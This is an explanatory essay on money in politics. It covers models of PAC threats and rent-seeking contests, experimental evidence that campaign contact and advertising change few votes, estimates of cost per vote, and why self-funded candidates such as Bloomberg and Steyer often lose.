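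The second prediction also received some support. In 2010 dollars, special-interest PACs gave an average of $182,000 to each easy winner and $138,000 to each candidate in the closest races. Partisan PACs did the opposite, giving an average of $112,000 to each easy winner and $202,000 to each candidate in the closest races.

These results are less decisive than they look. Special-interest PACs gave about $277,000 per close race, compared with $185,000 per lopsided one, because a close race has two serious candidates. In the simplest version of the model, PACs give nothing when the race is nearly even. Chamon and Kaplan reply that groups can't tell in advance exactly how close a race will be, and that a group that gains enough from the policy will still give in fairly close contests. A simpler explanation for one-sided giving is that a PAC that wants a good relationship with a member of Congress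 will not annoy her by funding her opponent.

Direct evidence of threats is rare, as one would expect if they work. Chamon and Kaplan's main example is the tobacco industry, which gave 51 percent of its PAC money to Republicans in 1990 and 79 percent in 1998, after Democrats had supported laws and lawsuits against it. Its total giving almost quadrupled. But the two largest tobacco PACs gave mostly to candidates who won with around 70 percent of the vote. This looks more like rewarding friends than punishing enemies by funding their challengers.

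The threat model comes closest to explaining why the sugar industry spends so little compared with what it gains. Of the industry's 17 PACs, 11 had at least $10,000 in reserve, the legal limit per candidate. Together they could threaten every House winner with a $110,000 donation to an opponent. Across 435 seats, those threats total $48 million, about 40 times what the PACs actually gave to House candidates. Chamon and Kaplan conclude that counting threats lowers the ratio of favours to money from about 1,000:1 to about 10:1. Dividing two years of gains by $48 million gives a ratio closer to 40:1, but that still leaves much less to explain.

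The calculation counts the same reserves repeatedly. The 17 PACs together had about $800,000, enough to carry out the full threat in only seven races. If a few dozen members had defied the industry together, it could not have punished them all. Like the lobbyist in Rasmusen and Ramseyer's model, the industry depends on legislators failing to coordinate.

The model also implies that raising a limit on campaign spending would give interest groups more influence, because they could threaten to spend more. They might actually spend less, since they could rely more on those threats. Low spending after a limit is lifted would therefore not show that their influence hadn't grown.

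### Prizes too large to fight over in proportion

Most contest models assume that a prize twice as large is worth twice as much effort. *Rent dissipation in share contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2020) drops that assumption. In its model, rivals divide a prize in proportion to what they spend, as regions might divide a public fund, and each extra dollar won matters less to them than the last, which economists call diminishing marginal utility.

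In one version, the value of winning an amount z is the square root of z, while each dollar of spending costs the same as the one before. If the prize becomes 100 times larger, its value to the winners rises only tenfold, and so does their spending. The share of the prize that they spend therefore falls by 90%, and it approaches zero as the prize keeps growing. If the prize is small enough, rivals spend more than it is worth in money, which may help explain why people in laboratory contests often overspend. A follow-up, *Rent dissipation in simple Tullock contests* (2022), extends the result to contests with a single winner.

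The figures for 2000 partly fit this. The defence and crop programmes were much larger than those for dairy or oil and gas, and their industries gave much less for each dollar they received. But in the square-root version, a larger prize should still attract more money in total. Defence firms gave less than half as much as oil and gas firms, although defence contracts were worth about 80 times the energy subsidies.

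It is also unclear why a company would behave this way. One person may value a second billion dollars less than the first, but a firm's shareholders can spend both. The model also measures the prize and the cost on different scales. If extra money matters little to a rich person, spending some of it on a political campaign should matter little too.

### High average returns and low marginal returns

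A company can have good reason to stop at $25 million even when it expects $500 million in return. This happens in Tullock's contest when two firms compete for $1 billion and r is 0.1. Each firm spends $25 million and has an even chance of winning, so the average return is $20 for every dollar spent. But the marginal return, on the next dollar, is only $1. If one firm doubled its spending to $50 million, its chance of winning would rise from 50 percent to 51.7 percent, so it would pay $25 million more for an expected gain of $17 million.

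The ratios that make political spending look like a bargain are all averages, which explains part of the puzzle. The first few thousand dollars may get a lobbyist a meeting with the right official, and the next million may not get a better one. Donors who understand this will stop spending early, however much they stand to gain.

Published examples also tend to be about winners. If 100 industries each spend $1 million seeking a favour worth $100 million and only one succeeds, that industry gets back 100 times what it spent, but the industries as a group only break even. In a Cato Unbound debate on whether business lobbies too little, the political scientist Raymond La Raja argued that a lucky few earn outsized returns while many lobbyists get nothing. Ansolabehere's *Empirical Assumptions about Rents* describes the returns as modest and broadly in line with other investments. The legal scholar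 Francesco Parisi added that seeking favours involves hidden costs.

The evidence from profits is ambiguous. *Political influence and corporate profits* points out that if rivals spent as much on getting rents as the rents were worth, those rents would not appear in company accounts. It cites a 2018 United Nations study that compared actual profits with a typical benchmark and found significant rents in many sectors. If those rents came from government, the firms did not spend them all on politics. But high profits can also come from a better product or from market power unrelated to politics.

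### Weak money or cheap influence

Some explanations imply that spending more would be a waste, because outcomes depend mainly on other things, promises are unreliable, or the first few dollars achieve most of what money can. Others imply that influence is cheap and a small sum is enough, because opponents are absent, politicians undercut each other, or a threat works without being carried out. Free-riding also implies that influence is cheap, because the members of a group pass up bargains that a single buyer would take. Disguised favours and diminishing marginal utility explain only why buyers might want the prize less, and are compatible with either view.

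Both families can produce the same figures. Suppose a firm spends about $10 million to win a favour worth $1 billion. In Tullock's model, this could mean either that the firm faces an equal rival and r is 0.04, or that r is 1 and its only opponent has $10 million at stake.

Now suppose a much richer buyer opposes the firm and spends $100 million. If r is 0.04, the newcomer's chance of winning is 52 percent. If r is 1, it is 91 percent, at least until the firm responds by spending more. A very large fortune therefore adds little to its owner's power if spending has little effect on who wins. But if influence is cheap, political spending has stayed low only because nobody with that much money has tried to buy influence.

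## How many votes does campaign spending change?

Elections are the best test of whether political money is weak, because officials count the votes and researchers can randomly choose who sees an advertisement. In the United States, spending changes few votes when both candidates are well known and carry party labels, but noticeably more when voters have barely heard of the candidates.

### Challengers and incumbents

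In 1978 the political scientist Gary Jacobson compared spending with results in elections to the House of Representatives. Challengers won more votes the more they spent, but incumbents' spending seemed to make little difference. Jacobson defended this conclusion with new evidence in *The Effects of Campaign Spending in House Elections* (1990). If he was right, a cap on spending would protect incumbents, because challengers would lose more votes than incumbents by spending less.

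Voters already know an incumbent, so her advertisements may tell them little. But the selection problem could produce the same pattern, because incumbents in trouble raise the most, as Cole did in the first section's example. Talented challengers also attract donors, which makes their spending look more effective than it is.

Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, tried to get round this by studying House races in which the same two candidates met more than once. Suppose a challenger spends $400,000 and wins 42 percent of the vote. Two years later she spends $800,000 against the same incumbent, who spends what he did before, and she wins 43 percent. Her talent and the district's leanings are the same as last time, so they cannot explain the extra point. In symbols, her vote share in race t is

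vₜ = q + aCₜ − bIₜ

Here C and I are the challenger's and the incumbent's spending, a and b are the effects of a dollar from each, and q is everything about the candidates and the district that stays the same. Subtracting the first race from the second removes q:

v₂ − v₁ = a(C₂ − C₁) − b(I₂ − I₁)

On this comparison, challengers' spending had roughly a tenth of the effect that earlier studies had found. Levitt concluded that spending hardly affects results, whoever does it.

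Subtracting one race from the other removes only the factors that stay the same in both. If a scandal hurts the incumbent between the two races and donors then rush to the challenger, the estimated effect of her spending still includes the votes she gained from the scandal. Candidates who get a rematch are also probably stronger than the average challenger, since a party has little reason to run someone again after a heavy defeat.

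### What experiments find

Field experiments avoid the selection problem, because researchers choose at random whom a real campaign contacts. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing studies with nine of their own. In the existing studies, contact within two months of a general election had an average effect close to zero. Kalla and Broockman's best guess was one changed vote per 800 people contacted, and they thought the data could support at most one per 175.

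For the new studies, they worked with a national canvassing organisation. It first recruited voters to an online survey with dozens of questions on many subjects, so that people would not connect it with a later visit. Canvassers then knocked on these voters' doors and, once the right person answered, talked about either the candidates or something unrelated. Both groups therefore included only people who had come to the door, and a follow-up survey measured whether the political conversation had made a difference.

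In the experiments measured during the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the average effect was −0.005 standard deviations, a loss of about a quarter of a percentage point. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of slightly less than 2. When Kalla and Broockman pooled all the studies of visits and phone calls close to an election, including some of their own that were not randomised, they found a gain of 0.58 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

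Leaflets can be worth paying for even if their effect is close to zero. If a leaflet costs 50 cents to print and post, changing one vote per 800 leaflets costs $400 a vote, and changing one per 175 costs less than $90. A rich campaign might be willing to pay either price. But the data are also consistent with leaflets changing no votes.

The same canvassers did better at getting people to vote. In North Carolina in 2016 they raised turnout among the people they spoke to by about 2 points. Kalla and Broockman estimate that canvassers would have gained more votes by mobilising existing supporters than by trying to persuade anyone.

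Advertisements have similarly small effects. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. Each week for 29 weeks, people in a national sample watched either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then rated the candidates and said how they would vote. The average advertisement moved its target's rating by 0.049 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could easily have been chance.

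Coppock and colleagues found little sign that the average hid large effects on particular groups. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally, and attacks worked about as well as praise. The biggest gain in any single test was 0.43 points on the rating scale, according to the paper's *Errata*. With 59 fairly small tests, a few will show large effects by chance. If a journal published only those few, readers would think that the right advertisement has a large effect.

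People in these experiments answered right after watching, so the results probably overstate the effect that one viewing at home has by election day. In a randomised field experiment, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) measured how digital advertisements, shown more than 1.1 million times, affected the Democratic share of the actual vote in each precinct. The effect was again small, and the estimate was fairly precise.

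### Why another message changes so few minds

Most people who vote in an American general election already prefer one party, and the ballot shows which candidate belongs to it. Kalla and Broockman argue that fewer and fewer voters hold views that would draw them to the other party. A Democrat who learns that the Democratic candidate supports abortion rights probably already agreed with her. By the last weeks of a campaign, voters have also heard most of the arguments from the news, and those who still don't know a fact may not care about it.

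Earlier in the year persuasion is easier, but it doesn't last. Kalla and Broockman found four studies that followed the same voters over time, including two of their own. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

| Election and method | Early contact, measured soon after | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| State legislature, mail | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Governor, television | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
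| Ohio Senate seat, visits | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| State legislature special election, visits | 5.8 | 1.9 | not measured |

Only the effects in the first column are clearly different from zero. The television advertisements, which supported Governor Rick Perry of Texas, lost their effect within a week. So if a campaign tests its message in spring and finds a 5-point gain, that gain may be gone by November.

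Opposing messages can also cancel out. If two candidates run equally persuasive advertisements equally often, both may change minds without changing the result. Total spending is therefore a poor guide to how spending affects votes. But cancelling out cannot explain the null results in the field experiments, because an opponent who doesn't know which households got a leaflet cannot aim a reply at them.

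The hundredth advertisement probably persuades fewer people than the first, because anyone it could persuade has already seen 99 others. Kalla and Broockman doubt that this saturation explains their results. Most voters in the competitive races they studied had received no other visit from someone trying to persuade them, and campaign contact did work in hard-fought primaries. But voters in those competitive races had seen months of news and advertising about the same candidates, so they may have been saturated even without other visits.

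### Unknown candidates and little-noticed offices

Voters in a primary can't rely on party labels, because the candidates all belong to the same party. Before Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary, visits from Kalla and Broockman's partner organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points, measured a week later. The estimate was still 9 points just before the vote, but was by then too imprecise to rule out chance. The average effect in other primaries was around 4 points. Voters can also be persuaded on ballot measures, which carry no party label either.

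In North Carolina, the canvassers left leaflets about two other races. Support rose by about 9 points in the state supreme court race, where the ballot did not list the candidates' parties, and by about 3.5 points in the governor's race, where it did. The estimates are rough, and some people may have had the leaflet in front of them when they answered the survey.

A campaign can sometimes find persuadable voters in a general election if it pays to search for them. In Oregon's 2008 Senate race, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and wrote only to those who shared its views, many of whom did not know that the Republican senator often disagreed with them. The letters moved their votes by 3.9 points. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman 2017) describes how the canvassing group Working America used early experiments to decide whom to visit.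 In one state, this added 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race, compared with ordinary targeting. Few campaigns can afford such a search, and it won't find enough persuadable voters in every race.

Television advertising is harder to study because no candidate will stop advertising just to provide a control group, according to The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work*. The political scientists John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw therefore compared neighbouring counties on either side of television market boundaries. They looked at how advertising in the last two months of each campaign related to the results of more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018.

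Their presidential figures show how much the selection problem matters. In a simple comparison of counties, a candidate who ran 100 more advertisements than the opponent got an extra 0.16 points of the vote. When they compared only neighbouring counties and allowed for each county's usual leanings, the gain fell to 0.02 points, so almost nine-tenths of the apparent effect came from other differences between places.

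The effects were larger for less prominent offices. The table's middle column gives the gain from running 100 more advertisements than the opponent. The last column gives the gain from moving from the largest advertising disadvantage to the largest advantage that a candidate could plausibly face.

| Office | 100 more advertisements | Heaviest disadvantage to heaviest advantage |
|---|---|---|
| President | 0.02–0.03 points | 0.5 points |
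| US Senate | 0.04–0.06 points | 1 point |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 points | 1.35 points |
| US House | 0.08–0.09 points | 0.9 points |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 points | 1.6 points |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 points | 1.5 points |

Voters' knowledge of the candidates probably explains much of the difference. In surveys, nearly everyone could rate the presidential candidates, but 20 to 40 percent could not rate candidates for the House or Senate. Advertising reduced the number of people with no opinion, more so for Congress than for the presidency. It had no consistent effect on which party's supporters turned out, so it seems to win votes mainly by persuasion.

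These results conflict with the experiments less than they appear to, because an effect of 0.02 points per 100 advertisements is far too small to detect in an experiment on a few thousand people. The results from primaries are less consistent. In 2016, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found that presidential advertisements worked no better during the primaries than in the general election, although many of the candidates they tested were already famous.

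### What an extra vote costs

An effect per advertisement becomes a price once one knows how many people vote and what airtime costs. Take an invented Senate race with 2 million voters in a state with one television market. Suppose that 100 more advertisements than the opponent cost $200,000 and raise a candidate's share by 0.05 points, the middle of the range for the Senate. The cost per vote is the price of the advertisements divided by the votes they gain:

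$200,000 / (0.0005 × 2,000,000) = $200

Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw also put the cost at about $200 in Senate races, compared with $125 for governors and $365 for presidents.

The price per vote stays at $200 only if the thousandth advertisement works as well as the first. Suppose instead that 20,000 of the voters are open to persuasion, and that every 100 advertisements win over 5 percent of those who have not yet changed their minds. The first 100 win 1,000 votes, as before. The next 100 win 5 percent of the remaining 19,000, which is 950 votes at $211 each.

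| Spent so far | Votes gained so far | Average cost per vote | Cost per vote of the next 100 advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | – | $200 |
| $2 million | 8,000 | $249 | $334 |
| $4 million | 12,800 | $312 | $558 |
| $10 million | 18,500 | $542 | $2,600 |

A campaign that has spent $10 million has paid an average of $542 per vote, but the next vote costs almost five times as much. However much it spends, the campaign can't win more than 20,000 votes by spending.

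The opponent can raise the cost per vote further by advertising more herself. If she adds one advertisement for every two the first candidate adds, that candidate's advantage in advertising grows only half as fast, and even the earliest votes cost about $400 each.

Data on real television advertising show less of this decline than the example does. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw found that a candidate's vote share rose in nearly a straight line as their advertising advantage grew, and flattened only at very high levels. But the two sides usually match each other's advertising, so few candidates have had an advantage large enough to show where the returns diminish. The finding is therefore weak evidence about a donor who spends 20 times as much as the other side, though it is good evidence about ordinary campaigns.

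*Empirical validation of the polarization transition in a double-random field model* (2025) presents a model in which heavy spending can push an electorate into a polarised state that the opponent then finds hard to reverse. If so, the return on spending could jump at some point instead of steadily shrinking. The model describes how spending and polarisation might interact but doesn't isolate the effect of the money, so theory doesn't settle the question either.

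Votes look much cheaper in France, where the law caps candidates' spending. In *The Price of a Vote*, Bekkouche and Cagé (2018) estimate that a vote cost about €6 in legislative elections and €32 in municipal ones. To find differences in spending that did not simply reflect popularity, they used a change in campaign funding law that affected some candidates more than others. They also found that spending by extreme-right candidates brought in far fewer votes than spending by other parties. In *The Heterogeneous Price of a Vote*, Bekkouche, Cagé and Dewitte extended the research to all French legislative and British general elections from 1993 to 2017.

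A price of €6 per vote is what one would expect if a candidate's first euros win the most votes and a cap prevents much further spending. But France differs from the United States in many other ways, including its number of parties. The municipal figure also runs against the American pattern, since votes in France cost more in the smaller elections.

### Choosing better advertisements

A campaign can lower its cost per vote by finding out which of its advertisements work. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that Democratic and left-leaning campaigns had run through Swayable, a company that tests advertisements on online samples. More than 500,000 people watched either one of 617 campaign videos or an unrelated public service announcement, then rated candidates or said how they would vote. The archive of experiments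 includes every relevant test, so disappointing results were not left out.

The average advertisement moved voting intentions by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Advertisements varied enough that one could easily be 50 percent better or worse than average. Hewitt and colleagues looked for features that would predict which advertisements worked best, such as attacking the opponent or showing ordinary people. Of the 39 possible patterns they checked, only one held in every set of elections where they could test it. Pushier advertisements improved candidates' ratings but did not reliably change voting intentions.

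Researchers are trying to isolate the effects of individual features of advertisements. *Causal Inference with Video Features as Treatments* (2026) presents a way to estimate how a candidate's appearance on screen affects viewers, after allowing for the advertisement's content and tone. For now, a campaign has to test its advertisements to learn which works best.

Hewitt and colleagues simulated the value of such tests to a Senate campaign. They assumed that an advertisement costs $15,000 to make and $2.50 per person to test, and that a vote costs $200 without testing. Testing would win a campaign with $1 million about 1,600 more votes and lower its cost per vote to about $150. A campaign with $5 million would gain about 15,200 more votes, and its cost per vote would fall to about $125. The richer campaign does better because it can test more advertisements and then show the best one to more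 people. In these simulations, the best share of the budget to spend on testing was 10 to 13 percent.

So testing can make larger budgets more efficient, the opposite of the pattern in the table above. But the simulation assumes that airtime alone costs $200 per vote at every budget, so it leaves out saturation. It also assumes that an advertisement that does 50 percent better in a survey will do 50 percent better on election day. Nobody has tested this, and some advertisements may have strong effects at first that fade faster. Effects in the surveys were about 100 times as large as effects in the field, according to the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*.

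### When a small effect decides a race

A gain of half a percentage point is small, but it can change who wins. Suppose a candidate in the invented Senate race is about to lose by 5,000 votes out of 2 million. She needs to win over just more than 2,500 of her opponent's voters, which would cost a little over $500,000 if the opponent did not respond. If she were about to lose by 80,000 votes, or 4 points, she would need to win over about 40,000, twice as many as advertising could persuade at any price. This is one reason candidates with huge personal fortunes can still lose.

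Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw calculate that a $10 million advertising advantage in one state might bring a presidential candidate 27,000 votes. In 2016 that would have been enough to change the result in Nevada, Maine, Michigan, Wisconsin or New Hampshire. They do not think advertising often changes a state's result, because that requires both a close race and a large advantage.

A donor who can pay for many races at once does not need to guess which will be close. Suppose that in ten Senate races like the invented one, the donor's candidate is equally likely to finish anywhere from 4 points behind to 4 points ahead. Raising the candidate's vote share by half a point would cost about $2.7 million per race, or $27 million in total. That would move each margin by a full point and turn about one of the ten races from a loss into a win. The total is about 6 percent of what Musk spent on the 2026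 congressional elections. But if the other side matched the advertising in every race, the $27 million would probably win no seats.

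## Why do candidates who pay for their own campaigns often lose?

Self-funded candidates can legally spend everything they own and have no donors to please, yet Steen (2006) found in *Self-Financed Candidates in Congressional Elections* that the great majority of those who ran for Congress lost. Their chance of winning tended to fall as they put in more of their own money, according to her summary in Campaigns & Elections, *Where Self-Funders Go Wrong*. This held even for experienced politicians, according to Truthout's *Wealthy candidates pay their own way*.

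Later counts also show that most self-funders lose. OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, looked at federal candidates who put at least $500,000 into their own campaigns. Its figures, published by InDepthNH, show that one of 30 won in 2004, 24 percent in 2012 and 12.5 percent in 2016. Truthout reports that 9 of 41 won in 2018. In state elections over nine years, 11 percent of self-financed candidates won, according to Poynter (2010). NOTUS's *Self-Funders Are Still Terrible at Getting Themselves Elected* (2026) counted a record 69 federal candidates who had spent more than $1 million of their own money, about two-thirds of whom were out of the race before November. One of those who lost early, former congressman David Trone, spent about $25 million on a House primary in Maryland and lost by 7 points.

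The lowest figure comes from The Washington Times (2013), which found that 1,752 candidates had paid for most of their own federal campaigns since 1990 and only 42 of them, or 2.4 percent, won. Such a count can include cheap campaigns that nobody else wanted to fund.

Win rates of 10 or 20 percent look worse than they are. If five equally strong candidates enter a party's primary for an open seat and the general election is a toss-up, each starts with a 10 percent chance of winning the seat. Most self-funders are newcomers, and many have to beat an incumbent, so many would lose whoever paid for their campaigns. The win rates do show that a personal fortune is far from guaranteeing office. To learn whether it helps at all, one has to compare self-funders with similar candidates who raised their money from other people.

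### Weak candidates need their own money

The political scientist Adam Brown made that comparison for state governors. He starts from the donors, who have little reason to back a candidate with no chance. In Brown (2009), in *Campaign Spending and Spurious Correlations*, a donor gives if

pB > C

Here C is the cost of the gift, B is what the donor hopes to gain, and p is the chance that the gift brings that gain. Suppose a company is considering a $5,000 gift and thinks that a governor who returns its calls is worth $50,000. For this donor, p is roughly the candidate's chance of winning, so the company will give only if that chance is above 10 percent. For a donor who wants to change the result, p is the chance that the gift will do so, which is also close to zero if the candidate is far behind.

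Some candidates may spend millions of their own money to improve a small chance of winning because they have already worked on the race for a year and risked their reputation on it.

Brown's records of 134 elections for governor between 1998 and 2006 mostly fit this account. Thirty percent of challengers put at least $50,000 into their own campaigns, compared with 10 percent of incumbents. Among the challengers, 39 percent of those with little political experience did so, but only 13 percent of the more experienced ones. Brown expected less self-funding in races without an incumbent, where a candidate's odds of winning are better, but found hardly any difference.

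Even a strong incumbent may spend his own money when a race gets close. Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader in the Senate, put in $1.6 million in 2008 and $1.8 million in 2014, when forecasters thought he might lose. He won both times. If many candidates do this, personal spending will rise with the risk of losing, which could produce Steen's pattern even if the money helps. The pattern also doesn't hold every year. In 2022, 16 of the 22 biggest self-funders lost, according to Political Wire's *Majority of Self-Funders Lost Their Races* (2022), but the six winners spent an average of about $37 million of their own money and the losers about $14 million.

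In the elections Brown studied, candidates who spent at least $1 million of their own money won 20 percent of the time, excluding races in which both candidates did. These were general elections between two major-party candidates, so crowded primaries cannot explain the low win rate. The candidate who raised more from donors won 83 percent of the time.

Brown then estimated how each kind of money went with votes, allowing for incumbency and the state's usual leanings. For a state of about 3.3 million people, his coefficients imply that an extra $10 million from donors went with 5 to 6 more points of the vote. An extra $10 million of the candidate's own went with about 1 point for Democrats and 3 for Republicans. (His text has total spending of $1 million adding 3 points, but the coefficients give 0.3.)

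Brown concludes that a candidate's own money has little effect on votes, and that donated money looks effective mainly because donors pick candidates who were going to do well anyway. An advertisement should persuade a viewer equally well whoever paid for it, so if donated dollars seem to win several times as many votes as personal ones, much of the difference must come from something other than the advertisements.

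The estimates are too imprecise to show how much effect personal money has. For Republicans, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 7 for each $10 million of personal money, and a 7-point gain would match the effect of donors' money. *Does Money Buy Votes?* (Brown 2013) added elections up to 2008 and accounted for the candidates' experience and the incumbent's popularity. The estimated gains were then a little under 5 points for donated money and 1 to 2 points for personal money. The gap did not depend on the three races with the heaviest personal spending.

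The selection problem biases both figures, in opposite directions. Donors favour likely winners, which makes donated money look more effective than it is. Candidates in trouble put their own money into their campaigns, which makes personal money look less effective than it is. The true effect of a campaign dollar probably lies between the two figures.

### What donors bring besides money

Raising money also builds support. Steen told OpenSecrets that a candidate with 1,000 contributors has 1,000 people who are interested in the campaign and want it to succeed. Some of them will put up signs, talk to their neighbours or give again. A candidate who pays for the campaign alone can hire staff and buy advertising without persuading anyone. Brown suggests that voters may also see a large number of donors as a sign that a candidate is worth considering.

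This explanation is hard to tell apart from the previous one, because a candidate who can persuade 1,000 strangers to give money could probably persuade strangers to vote for them even without the money.

Saikat Chakrabarti, a former congressional aide, spent about $10 million of his own money on the 2026 race for Nancy Pelosi's House seat in San Francisco, according to Axios' *What millions couldn't buy in California's two biggest races*. He lost in the primary to Scott Wiener, a state senator with years of experience in local politics, and Connie Chan, a member of the city's governing board. Chan had far less to spend, but labour unions supported her and Pelosi endorsed her late in the race. The political scientist Jason McDaniel told Axios that money can make a candidate's name known but cannot easily replace the endorsements and community ties that voters use as shortcuts. He thought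 money was better at scaring other candidates out of a race than at persuading voters once the campaign was under way.

If McDaniel is right that self-funders scare off rivals, studies of election results miss part of the effect of a candidate's money. They don't count strong candidates who stay out because a billionaire is running.

### Running on wealth and against it

Self-funders often present their wealth as proof of independence. Herb Kohl, a rich senator from Wisconsin, ran on the slogan "Nobody's Senator But Yours". He spent nearly $11 million on his 2000 and 2006 campaigns, raised less than $800,000 from others, and won both races. Donald Trump said in 2015 that he didn't need anybody's money, but his own $66 million made up less than a fifth of what his campaign raised.

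Opponents can portray self-funding as an attempt to buy the office. Endres's *Self-financed candidates and how voters perceive them* reports an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans rated candidates lower when they learned that the candidates were paying for their own campaigns, whereas independents rated self-funders higher than ordinary candidates. That would make self-funding most damaging in a primary, where committed partisans cast most of the votes. But people in an experiment read about self-funding in isolation, while voters in a real campaign learn much else about the candidate.

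### Bloomberg in 2020

Michael Bloomberg had been mayor of New York for 12 years and had a fortune of about $64 billion when he ran for the Democratic presidential nomination. His campaign therefore tests what money can do for a candidate who is already well known and experienced. He spent $1.12 billion, according to the federal filings in ProPublica's *Mike Bloomberg 2020, Inc*. That was more than all the other Democratic candidates together had reported spending when he left the race, but less than 2 percent of his fortune.

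Bloomberg entered the race on November 24, 2019, later than most of his rivals. He had little time to organise in the four states that voted in February, so he skipped them and prepared for Super Tuesday, March 3, when 14 states would vote. Few candidates can afford to advertise in that many states at once. Bloomberg spent $188 million before the end of December, $132 million of it on television.

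In early February, a delayed count in Iowa left the race without a clear leader, and Bloomberg doubled his television advertising. He spent $467 million that month, according to ProPublica, or about $16 million a day. His staff grew to about 2,400. NBC Bay Area reported that by the end of his campaign he had spent $453 million on television and at least $82 million on digital advertising.

Bloomberg's spending seemed to work at first. He rose in national polls from the low single digits when he entered the race to around 15 percent by mid-February. Rivals usually match each other's advertising, but Bloomberg's rivals could not match his.

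But voters had seen Bloomberg almost entirely through his own advertisements. The Democratic Party required candidates to have a minimum number of donors to join its debates. Bloomberg refused donations, so he missed the debates in December and January. The party dropped the requirement on January 31, and he first debated on February 19 in Nevada, less than two weeks before Super Tuesday.

His rivals attacked his record on stop-and-frisk, under which New York's police had stopped and searched large numbers of people, most of them Black or Latino. Elizabeth Warren and Joe Biden challenged him to lift the confidentiality agreements of women who had complained about his company, and he refused. Some commentators called his performance one of the worst in the history of presidential debates.

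Bloomberg may have lost because moderate Democrats united behind Biden, rather than because of the debate. On February 29 Biden won South Carolina by a wide margin, and within two days Pete Buttigieg and Amy Klobuchar left the race and endorsed him. This gave many moderate Democrats the single candidate they wanted. Biden won most of the Super Tuesday states, including some where he had hardly campaigned. Bloomberg won only American Samoa, a Pacific territory, with 175 votes, and withdrew the next day.

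The party's rules gave Bloomberg fewer delegates per vote than Biden. A candidate generally needed 15 percent of the vote in a state or district to win delegates there. In Texas, Bloomberg received 300,608 votes, or 14.4 percent, and won 11 delegates. That was one delegate for every 27,000 votes, compared with one for every 6,400 for Biden. Siegel and Kim of ABC News put Bloomberg's national total at 55 delegates, at roughly $18 million each.

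Bloomberg received about 2.5 million votes nationwide, so he spent an average of around $450 per vote. The last few hundred million dollars may have won very few of them. The result does not show that he was bound to lose, since moderates might have united behind him if Biden had done badly in South Carolina.

### Steyer's two campaigns

Tom Steyer, who made his fortune in a hedge fund, spent $342 million in the same presidential primaries and won no delegates. In November 2025 he entered the race for governor of California, and a poll showed him with 1 percent support. He then spent about $216 million of his own money, according to the Miami Herald's *Ad nauseam* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Tom Steyer wastes $550 million and 'everyone's time' in failed bids* (2026) puts the cost of the two campaigns at $557.8 million.

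California puts candidates of all parties in one primary, and the top two go on to the November election. Steyer's advertisements ran during news programmes, sitcoms, sport and the Puppy Bowl, and by late May he had reached 19 percent in the same poll. He won 22.9 percent in the certified count, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Election Results* (2026), and was eliminated. Xavier Becerra, a Democrat and former cabinet secretary, won 28.1 percent, and Steve Hilton, a Republican, won 24.7 percent.

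Steyer spent an average of $102 for each of his 2.1 million votes and finished 166,287 votes short of second place. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw estimated that an extra vote in a governor's race costs $125. At that price, he could have closed the gap for about $21 million, a tenth of what he had spent, and he had the money. Either extra votes had become much more expensive by then, or he could not tell before the count how close he was.

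Several people in the *Miami Herald*'s account blame Steyer's loss on too much advertising. Sheri Sadler, who buys advertising time for Democratic campaigns, had a gut feeling that voters thought he was trying to buy their votes. She said she had seen the same thing when she placed $50 million of advertising for Rick Caruso, a billionaire who lost the 2022 race for mayor of Los Angeles. But many people voted for Steyer even if they were tired of him. He did better on election day than in the last of these polls, and Weigel (2026), in *Why Democrats rejected ‘class traitor’ Steyer in California*, notes that he was strong in the ballots that arrived last.

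Weigel gives more weight to the fear that, with so many Democrats running, Republicans would take the top two places. The state party published polls on that risk. After Eric Swalwell, a leading Democrat, dropped out, those polls showed Becerra rising, and voters who wanted a safe choice moved to him. Steyer, like Bloomberg, lost ground to a rival who voters could see was gaining support. But the crowded field alone does not explain the result, since Steyer finished 480,000 votes behind Becerra.

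His wealth was also awkward for his campaign. He called himself a class traitor, supported a tax on billionaires and said that nobody could buy him. One of his strategists told Weigel that "billionaire" had in effect become his first name. Katie Porter, another Democrat in the race, pointed out in a debate that he was paying for his campaign with money from fossil fuels. In May he was slightly behind Becerra even among strongly liberal voters, the group his platform should have pleased most.

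Fox News reported that Steyer blamed his loss on corporations, including Chevron and Meta, which he said had spent $55 million against him. Their spending may have cost him votes, but he spent about four times as much.

### Losses that money does not explain

Expensive campaigns had failed in California before. Al Checchi, a former co-chairman of Northwest Airlines, spent more than $40 million in 1998 and lost the Democratic primary for governor. Meg Whitman, the former head of eBay, spent $144 million in 2010. She won the Republican nomination but lost the general election in a strongly Democratic state.

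Vivek Ramaswamy, a biotech billionaire, had never held office when he ran for governor of Ohio as a Republican in 2026. *Massive spending gap in Ohio gubernatorial race* (Trau, 2026) reports that by July he and an allied committee had spent nearly $9 million on advertisements, compared with $100,000 for the Democrat, Amy Acton. By mid-October his campaign had spent $28.5 million on media and hers had spent $18.5 million, according to *Indian-American Ramaswamy's campaign owes him $41.3 million as Acton outraises him* (IANS, 2026). Acton raised more than Ramaswamy in the last reporting period, $3.9 million to his $1.5 million.

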